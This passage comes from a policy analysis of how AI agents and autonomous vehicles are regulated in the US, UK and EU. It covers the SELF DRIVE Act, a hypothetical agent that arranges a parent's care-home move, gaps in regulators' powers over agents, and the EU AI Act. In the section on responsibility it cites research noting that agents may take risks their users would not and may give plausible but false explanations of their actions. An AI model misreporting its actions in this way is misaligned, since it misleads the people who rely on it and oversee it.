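| Manufacturers need a safety case before selling | On enactment |
| States can no longer prohibit sale if the manufacturer has one | On enactment |
| NHTSA creates a national crash database by rule | 30 September 2026, already past |
| NHTSA issues its rule on safety cases | 30 September 2027 |
| NHTSA recommends further standards | Within four years of enactment |

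If NHTSA misses the 2027 deadline, it only has to explain why to Congress. The states' powers do not return.

Some protection would remain in the meantime. A manufacturer could not lawfully sell a system without a safety case, NHTSA could pursue defects, and injured people could still sue. But NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked, and the manufacturer would choose the acceptance criteria for its own system. If the bill displaced the California DMV's review, nobody in government would have to read the evidence before a commercial service started in California. This would be a gap in the strict sense whenever NHTSA had not asked for the case, because the state would have no power to act and NHTSA would not have the information.

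Crash reporting has the same problem. The bill would stop states from requiring their own reports of serious crashes unless their law matched the federal one. NHTSA's present order would continue until the new database replaced it, but the states' access to federal crash data depends on a rule that NHTSA has not written. The new federal deadline would be at least 30 days after a crash, whereas California requires a report within five days.

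Congress could avoid most of this by following the existing vehicle safety statute, which overrides state standards only once a federal standard is in effect. For driving software, manufacturers would get one national rule once NHTSA issued it, and NHTSA's supporters would have a reason to press the agency to finish. According to Fischer, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked for a voluntary pilot programme with power to override state laws, which would be narrower than the bill. Congress could require NHTSA to review each company's safety case before the company enters that programme.

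### Where the bill stands

A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026 to send the SELF DRIVE Act to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill has gone no further. An industry group that represents Waymo supported it and unions resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

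Driverless trucks have a separate bill because the House divides the subject much as the agencies do. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles trucking operations, which FMCSA regulates, while Energy and Commerce handles vehicle safety, which NHTSA regulates. The transportation committee approved its truck rules 62 to 2 in May, as part of a $580 billion transport bill called BUILD America 250. The rules would require a national safety standard within two years and a safety case showing that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Existing federal preemption of state truck safety laws would also cover driverless trucks.

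Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act hoped to attach it to the same transport package, but Holland & Knight (2026) found in late July that the package had not moved in the House since the committee vote. Congress instead extended the current transport law to 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes Continuing Resolution and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension Act* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce both in a House with a Democratic majority. The truck rules have better prospects than the car rules. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch. The other committee handles the car rules, and its subcommittee passed the SELF DRIVE Act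 by a single vote under Republican control.

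## General AI agents under sector regulators

A general AI agent is harder to assign to one regulator than a driverless vehicle is, because a single task can fall under several regulators. The House can send driverless cars to one committee and driverless trucks to another because cars and trucks are easy to tell apart.

### Moving a parent into care

Suppose a woman's father can no longer live alone. She holds his power of attorney, which lets her make decisions for him, and she subscribes to a general-purpose agent. She gives it access to his medical records and his brokerage and pharmacy accounts, and tells it to get him into a good care home by the end of the month. The agent compares homes, sends his records to the best one, sells some of his investments for the deposit, renews a prescription and signs the contract.

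| Act | United States | United Kingdom (England for care homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing homes | State agencies license homes; CMS sets standards for nursing homes that take public insurance; the FTC polices deceptive rankings | The Care Quality Commission inspects homes; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices misleading comparisons |
| Sharing health records | The Department of Health and Human Services, under the health privacy law HIPAA; the FTC for many apps outside it | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) |
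| Selling investments | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and the brokers' own regulatory body, FINRA | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
| Renewing a prescription | State medical and pharmacy boards; the FDA for medical software | The professional regulators of doctors and pharmacists; the medicines agency, MHRA, for medical software |
| Signing the contract | State courts; the FTC and state attorneys general for unfair practices; CMS for nursing-home admission terms | The courts; the CMA for unfair terms |

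Most of these regulators have firm power over the business the agent deals with, whether a care home, clinic, broker or pharmacy. Their power on the agent's side is less consistent and depends on whether they are dealing with the user, the firm that deploys the agent as a service, or the developer that trained the underlying model. The deploying firm and the developer may be the same company.

| Act | The user | The firm deploying the agent | The model's developer | Harm that nobody may answer for |
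|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing homes | Her duties as attorney | Consumer law, if it misleads her | No specific duty | An honest but poor choice of home |
| Sharing records | In Britain, exempt for purely household matters | British data protection law; in the US, FTC rules but usually not HIPAA | Bound if it handles the records itself | Little in Britain, more in the US |
| Selling investments | Her duties as attorney | Financial law, if the service counts as a regulated activity | No specific duty | An unsuitable sale by an agent outside the financial rules |
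| Renewing a prescription | Her duties as attorney | Device law, if it gives the agent a medical purpose | The same test | A wrong answer to the clinic about his symptoms |
| Signing the contract | Her duties as attorney; the contract normally binds her father | Consumer law in its dealings with her | No specific duty | A bad contract that is nonetheless lawful |

The EU AI Act does put duties on model developers, but neither country in the table has an equivalent.

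Whether HIPAA covers an agent that handles health records depends largely on who deploys it. HIPAA binds clinics, hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. The trade publication Forkast states that healthcare agents must comply with HIPAA, which is true of an agent that a hospital deploys but usually not of one that a patient's daughter picked for herself. Once the clinic has sent the records at her request, the FTC is the main federal agency that can object to what the agent's provider does with them. In Britain, the ICO has power over the provider in either case because data protection law applies across sectors.

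In England, an attorney like the daughter generally cannot delegate her decisions unless the document allows it, and many American states have a similar rule. No court seems to have decided whether telling software to "sell what you need to" counts as delegating. If it does, she may herself be in breach, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The prescription is the easiest step if a doctor reads the request, because the agent is then doing clerical work. In Utah, however, the request could go to Doctronic's AI, in which case software would both send and read it.

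Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed it. Federal rules prohibit nursing homes from requiring a relative to personally guarantee the fees as a condition of admission. An AI agent that accepts every term on the admission form could still sign such a guarantee on a relative's behalf, and the relative would then have to contest it.

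The worst outcome may come from the order of the agent's steps rather than from any single step. Suppose the agent sells the shares to have the deposit ready, and the home then reads the father's records and turns him down. He now owes tax on the sale and has no place in the home. The broker carried out a valid order, the clinic sent records it had permission to send, and the home was right to assess him, so each regulator could examine its own step and find nothing wrong. The mistake was to sell before the home had agreed, and no regulator's remit covers the order in which an agent does things. The father might be able to sue, but for regulators this is a gap in the strict sense.

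### Why cars and drones are easier

In California, a robotaxi company's permit covers only the areas it has named, but a general AI agent has no such geographic limit. The firm that deploys it may be in California, with servers in Ireland and a customer in Leeds. British regulators can make rules for foreign firms that serve British customers, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that the firms' home governments may object.

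A general AI agent also has no fixed purpose, so a regulator whose authority depends on intended use, such as the FDA, has little basis for regulating it.

Waymo needed approval from two state agencies before it could carry paying passengers in San Diego. The care agent, by contrast, could sell shares once the daughter gave it a password. Nobody filed an application, so no official had occasion to consider whether the agent should be trading.

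An agent's capabilities also depend on tools that someone connects to it later. A developer may test its model thoroughly without knowing that a user will link it to a pharmacy. Reed and his co-authors at Queen Mary University of London add that an agent can recruit other AI systems and that its behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions. A maker of medical software can list its planned changes for the FDA in advance, but the developer of a general agent would have to list tools that other people haven't built yet.

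The businesses that hold the accounts do have some control over agents. A broker can refuse to let them log in, much as San Francisco's airport could set terms for Waymo. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance requested by the FCA's board, reports that payment firms are developing spending limits for agents and records that identify the agent, the customer's consent and the transaction. The accounts and tools an agent can reach are probably the closest thing it has to an operational design domain, and a regulator could restrict them roughly as the DMV barred Waymo from freeways. But a broker might also shut out agents because they help customers move to a cheaper rival.

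### "Existing law already applies"

British regulators have explained in some detail why they think their powers already cover AI agents. The FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (31 March 2026) records their agreement that agents do not fall outside existing regimes, and that a firm stays responsible for obeying the law however much its agent does alone. The paper is a foresight exercise and not a statement of policy, but all four regulators' statements in it support this position.

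Its main example is a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, books deliveries, applies personal discounts and gives refunds. All four regulators could have an interest in it:

- The ICO, because the assistant reads customers' purchase histories and may make significant decisions about them automatically, such as whether to offer credit.
- The FCA, if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance.
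- The CMA, if it mishandles refunds, relies on unfair terms or exchanges sensitive information with competitors.
- Ofcom, if it searches several websites and so counts as a search service, with duties about illegal content and content harmful to children.

Ofcom's inclusion in the example is the least well supported. The paper specifies that the assistant does not offer general comparison across other shops' sites, but then includes Ofcom on the assumption that the assistant looks up other shops' prices.

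The CMA has also published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. According to the DRCF paper, the CMA's position is that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision. The CMA advises businesses to train their agents well, monitor and refine them, and have people oversee them. It can now decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first.

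Blaming the computer has a poor record as a defence. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice its chatbot had given a passenger.

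In each of these cases, though, a known organisation had used the system on its own customers or claimants. The same is true of the DRCF's retailer. But the daughter's agent works for her, and the firm behind it is not a care home, a broker or a pharmacy. Existing law does apply to the sale of her father's shares, but most clearly to the broker, who did nothing wrong.

### How far the financial rules stretch

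The Mills Review, published in July 2026, found that the FCA's overall framework "remains sound". Firms that responded wanted to know how to apply the current system to AI and did not ask for a different one.

The review also contains the best evidence against applying that verdict to agents like the daughter's. It describes five roles a person can have. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant makes the decision after the AI has recommended something. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors what it does within agreed limits. The review then identifies where each part of financial regulation comes under pressure.

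| Part of the framework | What it does | Where serious pressure begins |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Decides which activities need FCA authorisation | When the AI recommends and a person decides |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Reserves personal recommendations for authorised firms | When the AI prepares actions and a person approves them |
| Operational resilience | Makes firms plan for disruption to important services | When the AI prepares actions and a person approves them |
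| Senior Managers Regime | Makes named managers take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | When the AI acts and a person observes |
| Consumer Duty | Makes firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | When the AI acts and a person observes |

An agent given a month to arrange everything is at the observer end, where all five are under strain. Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous, and doubts that full autonomy would suit the framework or British public opinion. That may be right about banks, which have compliance departments, but a tired daughter with a deadline has fewer reasons to check each step.

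The FCA's perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates, matters most here because a firm outside it owes the FCA none of the other duties. British financial law regulates listed activities that a firm carries on by way of business, whatever technology it uses. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, the FCA's view is that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside. Gareth Fatchett of the law firm FS Legal disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing for serious scrutiny of the conclusion that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice.

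The DRCF's paper acknowledges in its retail example that arranging deals in investments can also need authorisation. So whoever is right about advice, the FCA's position on chatbots should not automatically cover an agent that places an order to sell shares. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA study general-purpose AI outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, that is, by early January 2027, and that it examine the rules on both arranging and advice.

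In the meantime, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, has asked providers of general-purpose AI for clear and consistent warnings when their tools produce financial information or advice. She said on 19 October that the regulator was building six of the review's seven recommendations into current work. EconoTimes reports that in one FCA survey, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In another, of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to recourse after advice from a general-purpose tool.

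A disclaimer works better for a chatbot than for an agent. Someone who reads that a chatbot's answer isn't regulated advice can still decide not to follow it. If an agent has already sold her shares, she no longer has that choice, and she learns from the disclaimer only that she has nowhere to complain.

Bringing every general agent inside the regulatory perimeter would also have a downside, because only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and many of the others would realistically have no help without AI. Authorised firms complain that the rules stop them from giving the personal help that unregulated AI offers. A narrower rule might cover only agents that can move money, and leave general conversation about pensions unregulated.

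### Responsibility without control

Reed and colleagues accept that regulators can hold firms responsible for what their agents do. They doubt that this will prevent much harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulation makes a firm responsible for a risk on the assumption that the firm can foresee and control it.
2. A firm that uses an agent sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, and it may choose one that nobody expected.
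3. The knowledge that would help is scattered. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt the model know the sector but not all the weaknesses. The firm at the end knows its own plans, and may not have heard about the weaknesses at all.
4. The firm with the legal duty may therefore lack the knowledge and control to carry it out, and its compliance can turn into paperwork.

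Employers cannot fully predict their employees either, and the law has long held them liable for what employees do at work. Reed and his co-authors reply that agents are less predictable than people. An agent may mistake correlation for cause, take risks its user would not, or give a plausible but false explanation of what it did. But this is only a partial answer, because an employer is liable for its employees' mistakes partly because it chose to use them and profits from their work, and the same is true of a firm that deploys an agent. Making the firm liable also gives it a reason to keep agents away from tasks it cannot check.

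The point about scattered knowledge is harder to answer. If a developer knows that its model tends to rely on old documents and keeps this confidential, a broker that uses the model will not learn of the problem by being fined. Contracts can help a little, because the FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to make suppliers disclose material problems and open their data and premises to inspection. Some suppliers now offer special terms for financial firms as a result. The daughter has no such leverage, because she accepted the standard terms when she subscribed.

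Divided authority can increase the legal risk of monitoring an agent closely, because other regulators may also use the evidence a firm collects for one of them. If a bank finds bias while monitoring its software for the FCA, that finding could also be evidence of a breach of data protection law and the EU AI Act. A firm that checks less can plead ignorance to all of its regulators. The ICO says it considers self-reporting when deciding how to respond, but any leniency it shows does not bind other regulators.

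Data protection law and British financial rules require particular outcomes, so the reason for a failure should not matter. In practice, once a regulator has published guidance, it is usually more lenient with firms that followed it. Reed and his colleagues place the resulting standard somewhere above reasonable care and well short of an absolute duty.

### Rules that assume an older business

Legislators also write laws with a particular kind of business in mind. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that a user generates, uploads or shares on a service and that other users may encounter. In its investigation of the social network X, Ofcom could assess how X dealt with illegal AI-generated images on its platform. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok, the AI system, when people used it as a separate service. Parliament had designed the Act for services where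 people post things for one another, and a person using an image generator alone did not fit that design.

Reed and his co-authors add a case in which no person makes the content. A company tells an agent to promote its business. The agent decides what to post and has the platform's own AI write it, so it is not obvious that "a user" generated the content.

The care task has several of these mismatches. HIPAA dates from 1996, when a patient's records mostly sat with clinics and insurers. Financial law is written for advisers who know they are in the business of giving advice, and the law on powers of attorney is written for a person who weighs each decision. The rules still apply to the parties that fit these assumptions, such as the clinic, the broker and the daughter, but the company whose product made most of the choices may have the fewest duties.

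Reed and colleagues still end up fairly close to the regulators they criticise. They conclude that required outcomes, guidance and internal controls remain the right tools, but want regulators to add duties for suppliers and monitoring while the agent is running. Microsoft funded the work, though it is unlikely to benefit from extra duties for AI suppliers.

They also suggest that, where no better measure exists, an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a human's would be in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses a similar test for cars. The test would work for the sale of the father's shares, because a competent person would have waited for the home to accept him before selling. But a regulator would need the power to apply it to the whole task, and each regulator has authority over only part of the task.

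### What Washington has issued

The American laws in the first table apply to agents as they do to any other product or service. Federal advice on how to apply them seems scarce. Forkast quotes a July 2026 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, that there is "no known US government guidance specifically on agentic AI".

That sentence is weaker evidence than it looks. The Congressional Research Service note, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, is about military uses and hacking. Its February version took an almost identical statement from a Defense Department information centre, which had published a study of agentic AI in June 2025. The July update covers the same subjects, according to a summary by Legis1, a political news service. Nothing in either account suggests that the researchers reviewed what the FTC, the FDA and the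 Securities and Exchange Commission had published. Forkast makes the broader claim that no major jurisdiction had issued guidance specifically on autonomous agents by the middle of 2026, but the CMA had done so.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Better security might stop a thief from taking over the daughter's agent without stopping the agent itself from selling too early. A 2025 GAO overview described AI agents as limited to specific purposes, such as software development and autonomous vehicles, but that description is no longer accurate.

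AI agents are still regulated when an agency hasn't issued guidance, because firms can obey a statute without it. But the lack of guidance affects which firms launch first. A cautious company may keep its agent away from brokerage accounts until the Securities and Exchange Commission explains when an agent counts as an investment adviser. A bolder company can decide that its agent isn't an adviser and launch it, much as Tesla did with the Cybercab while Zoox waited for an exemption.

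### Twelve incidents and no investigation

A general agent can also do harm in several sectors without doing enough in any of them to attract attention. In a hypothetical case, three regulators each open an investigation once a product has caused ten incidents in their sector. One agent sometimes relies on an out-of-date document when a newer one exists, and over a year it causes four incidents in each sector. No regulator opens an investigation, although the agent has caused twelve incidents in total.

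| Regulator | What the reports describe | Incidents | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care homes | Families who budgeted from last year's price list | 4 | No |
| Investments | Sales under instructions that the client had withdrawn | 4 | No |
| Medicines | Renewal requests for a dose that the doctor had changed | 4 | No |
| All three together | One agent that uses old documents | 12 | Yes, if anybody adds them up |

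With these thresholds, the agent could cause 27 incidents, nine in each sector, before any regulator had to look at it.

The combined figure is also better evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an ordinary agent causes an average of two incidents a year in each of three sectors, at random and independently. The chance that it causes four or more in a given sector in one year is about 14%, so a regulator that sees four could reasonably attribute them to chance. The chance of twelve or more across all three sectors is only about 2%.

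Regulators can add up incidents across their reports only if each report identifies the agent. The care regulator's reports will probably name the home instead, and the other two regulators' reports will name a broker and a pharmacy. If several firms sell the same model under different brands, the reports may also need to identify the model and the tools it was using. Regulators would also need to know how many tasks the agent had carried out, because twelve incidents would be alarming in a thousand moves but not in ten million. NHTSA has the same problem with crash reports that lack mileage.

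Pooling also causes false alarms. If the regulators applied the same threshold of ten to the combined total, about one ordinary agent in twelve would reach it each year by chance. They might do better to set a higher threshold, or to let ten incidents trigger a few questions to the company and leave the full investigation for later.

Britain has some of what this would require. Rusu said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity and authority, but gave no deadline. If brokers, pharmacies and care homes all recorded the same identifier for an agent, someone could match their reports. But of the three regulators in the example, only the investment regulator would have a real counterpart in the DRCF, since neither the Care Quality Commission nor the medicines agency is a member. Mills recommends that the forum consider how to involve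 non-member regulators.

The review also proposes a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms or authorities. The plan is meant for large events, such as a failure at a model provider that many banks use. Rusu wants reports of major incidents to include significant AI failures and near misses. Small and apparently unrelated problems affecting twelve families would probably not qualify under either proposal.

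## A cross-sector law above the sector regulators: the EU AI Act

An agent that causes four incidents in each of three sectors may escape attention because no regulator has the job of watching the agent itself. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, could give someone that job. It applies to AI in every field, alongside the laws on medicine, finance and aviation. If the daughter and her father lived in Lyon, her agent would come under both the Act and the rules for each step of the move.

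### Who enforces the Act

The Act gives companies different duties depending on their role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, a system provider turns a model into a product such as an agent, and a deployer uses that product in its work. The daughter has no duties as a deployer because she uses the agent for private purposes.

In each EU country, market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale obey the law, enforce the Act's rules on most AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to make the AI Office the only enforcer for many systems that run on their provider's own model. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of this authority to 2 August 2026.

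| What needs supervision | Who enforces the Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| An agent whose provider, or its corporate group, also made the model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| An agent built on another company's model | A national authority |
| AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| A business that uses an agent it did not make | A national authority |

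The exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police, border agencies and banks provide (reproduced from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). National authorities keep responsibility for these mainly because the sectors already have their own supervision.

Similar agents can therefore have different supervisors. Suppose a large developer sells an agent built on its own model, and a start-up in Lyon builds a rival on the same model. If the model tends to rely on old documents, both agents will make the same mistakes, but the AI Office will supervise the developer's agent and a French authority will supervise the start-up's. The AI Office can still pursue the developer over the model itself, so it could at least connect the two agents' mistakes.

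For this role, a new Article 75a lets the AI Office demand information, enter business premises, order a company to explain its AI system and give access to it, and make the company keep relevant data. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's exclusive authority can only ask the AI Office to investigate, and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. That is slow if an agent is already doing harm, whereas California's DMV suspended Cruise within about three weeks of the crash.

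Information may also fail to reach the authorities that need it. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's authority causes a serious incident, its provider reports to the AI Office, which must inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Dublin and its system seriously injures someone in Lyon, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but this provision would not require it to tell the French one. Article 75a also restricts the use of information the AI Office collects under it to the purposes of the AI Act, so a financial supervisor might be unable to use that evidence in a case under financial law.

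### What is a general agent for?

Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under certain EU laws. It is also generally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

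Comparing care homes and selling shares are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is, and the daughter could ask the same agent to do that for her firm the next day. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by declaring another purpose, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use the agent.

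Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), as Gardhouse and her co-authors summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, an agent whose manual explains how to sort CVs would still count as high-risk even if a line in its terms of service excluded that use.

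This default is much stricter than American device law's treatment of general-purpose products, but the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider that properly excludes high-risk uses also has fewer duties to firms that adapt its system for them. If a recruitment firm adapts an office agent to rank applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one. The agent's original maker would normally have to give the firm technical documents, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. Under the amended Article 25, the maker has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody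 should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

That is fair to a maker that has tried to keep its product out of recruitment. But the recruitment firm then has a legal duty without the knowledge it needs to fulfil that duty, which is the problem Reed and his colleagues identified in Britain. Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information they will share, but a maker that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

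### How often is the answer unclear?

Ordinary business software can be hard to classify too. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes industrial use of AI, tried to classify 106 systems from a public library of examples. The systems came from ten business functions, including accounting, marketing and human resources. The researchers asked whether each one was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act prohibited it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

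| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

Many of the doubts came from undefined terms. For example, the rules on employment covered software that allocates tasks, but the researchers could not tell when a recommendation counted as a task. They were also unsure about bridge-mounted cameras that check passing trains for damage. The cameras are not part of the train or the railway, but people could get hurt if the cameras miss something.

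Gardhouse and colleagues cite this study to show how difficult classification is, but it is weaker evidence about the law now in force. appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act. Some of the descriptions were too short to classify, and the sample was not representative and left out specialised uses in fields such as medicine and education. The researchers' discussions with European institutions also suggested that most unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

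Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, still describe classification under the final Act as complex, requiring legal, technical and domain expertise. Providers normally classify their own systems, much as American carmakers certify their own cars, and a small firm that builds agents may have only the technical expertise.

### Two laws for one medical device

Suppose a company sells eye-screening software like IDx-DR in Europe. European device law generally requires diagnostic software to pass an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. Because the software needs this outside assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

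The company therefore has to meet two sets of requirements. Under device law, it must show that the software is safe and detects eye disease as well as the company says. The AI Act adds requirements on matters such as training data, human oversight and resistance to attack. The notified body checks both in one procedure. After the software goes on sale, a national authority enforces the AI Act, even if the company also made the underlying model.

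The 2026 amendment kept this arrangement but changed the timetable and some of the details.

| Question | Original Act | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| When do the high-risk rules apply to medical devices? | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| When do they apply to listed uses such as recruitment? | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| What if device law already gives equal protection? | Both sets of requirements apply, though a company can combine some of the work | The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit |
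| How does a notified body qualify under both laws? | It applies under each | It can make one application, if device law provides for one |

The EU postponed the rules largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Notified bodies that already work under device law must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, which leaves about six months to process their applications before the rules for devices begin.

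The delay can exempt some systems beyond the new dates, because the high-risk rules will not cover a system already on sale by then unless its design changes significantly. If the company sells its first copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, though device law would still apply to the product. A general agent would probably lose this exemption sooner, because developers often replace the underlying models.

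The AI Act is likely to duplicate some product law, although the amendment's preamble describes it as complementing that law without duplicating it. If there were never any duplication, the Commission would not need a power to limit equivalent requirements. The duplication offers little of the protection that Landau saw in redundancy, because the same notified body checks both sets of requirements using the same company's data. Removing a duplicate requirement should therefore put patients at little extra risk, provided that the device rule is as strict.

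The EU chose a sectoral approach for machinery. The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct application to machines and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU will then run both arrangements at once. Comparing them may show which works better, although machines and medical devices differ in many other ways.

### Does the Act fit agents?

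Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents. They object that it regulates models and systems as if they were finished products whose risks a provider can assess before sale, even though an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it receives later.

Some of the requirements are also hard to apply to open-ended work. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, but *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance. It has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single answer is correct. The Act also requires a way to bring a high-risk system to a safe stop, but stopping the daughter's agent after it had sold the shares would not reverse the sale.

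The objection is weaker against the rules for the most powerful models. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, to assess and reduce that risk. The 24 developers that have signed a voluntary Code of Practice must also test how a model behaves with tools and as part of a larger system. But the Code's four compulsory subjects are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An agent that sells an old man's shares too early does far less harm than these, and if it isn't classed as high-risk either, the Act gives him very little protection.

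The second part of the critique is that too many parties shape what an agent does, so knowledge of its risks is spread among them, as Reed and colleagues also argued. A company that makes the tool connecting an agent to a pharmacy may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to make it share what it knows. The cause of an incident can also be hard to establish when the model, the tool and the settings all played a part, and a provider's duty to report depends on a causal link.

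Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. This would help with an agent that had caused twelve small incidents only if companies had reported them. The duty to report currently covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most powerful models, so it would not cover a family that budgeted from last year's price list.

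Finally, they doubt that the authorities have enough experts. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but some of them work on subjects such as robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Pay makes recruitment harder:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
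| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | $200,000–$340,000 |

Gardhouse and colleagues also note that METR employs 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. That comparison is less informative than the pay figures, because the AI Office can order companies to hand over evidence and can appoint outside experts. The 2026 amendment calls for "adequate resources" for the office but gives no figure and leaves funding to the EU's budget process. National authorities may be in a worse position. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, many countries have been late in setting them up, and how they will coordinate with the EU remains unclear in several areas.

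### More laws for each thing an agent does

The AI Act leaves in place the other laws that apply to an agent, and it does not put the AI Office in charge of the regulators that enforce them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps some of the obligations that an agent's actions can trigger.

| What the agent does | What it can trigger |
|---|---|
| Looks up a customer's order history | Data protection law |
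| Ranks job applicants | The AI Act's high-risk rules, and data protection limits on automated decisions |
| Judges whether someone can repay a loan | The AI Act's high-risk rules |
| Gives investment advice | Financial services law (MiFID II) |
| Publishes posts on an online platform | The Digital Services Act |
| Writes code that goes into a connected product | The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements |

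They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This is good advice for a customer-service agent with a fixed set of tools, but it is much harder to follow for a general agent.

Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They wrote before the EU adopted the 2026 amendment, which postpones the requirements but does not make an untraceable agent easier to document. A provider may have to limit what its agent can learn or do before selling it for a high-risk use.

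In Lyon, the daughter's agent could fall under data protection, financial and consumer authorities, as well as whoever enforces the AI Act. The Act adds a regulator that can examine the agent as a product, but it does not clearly close the gap over the order of the agent's steps. Even if the agent were high-risk, the Act's risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a tax bill from selling shares too early is hard to count as harm to any of these.

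### Gaps that a general law can close

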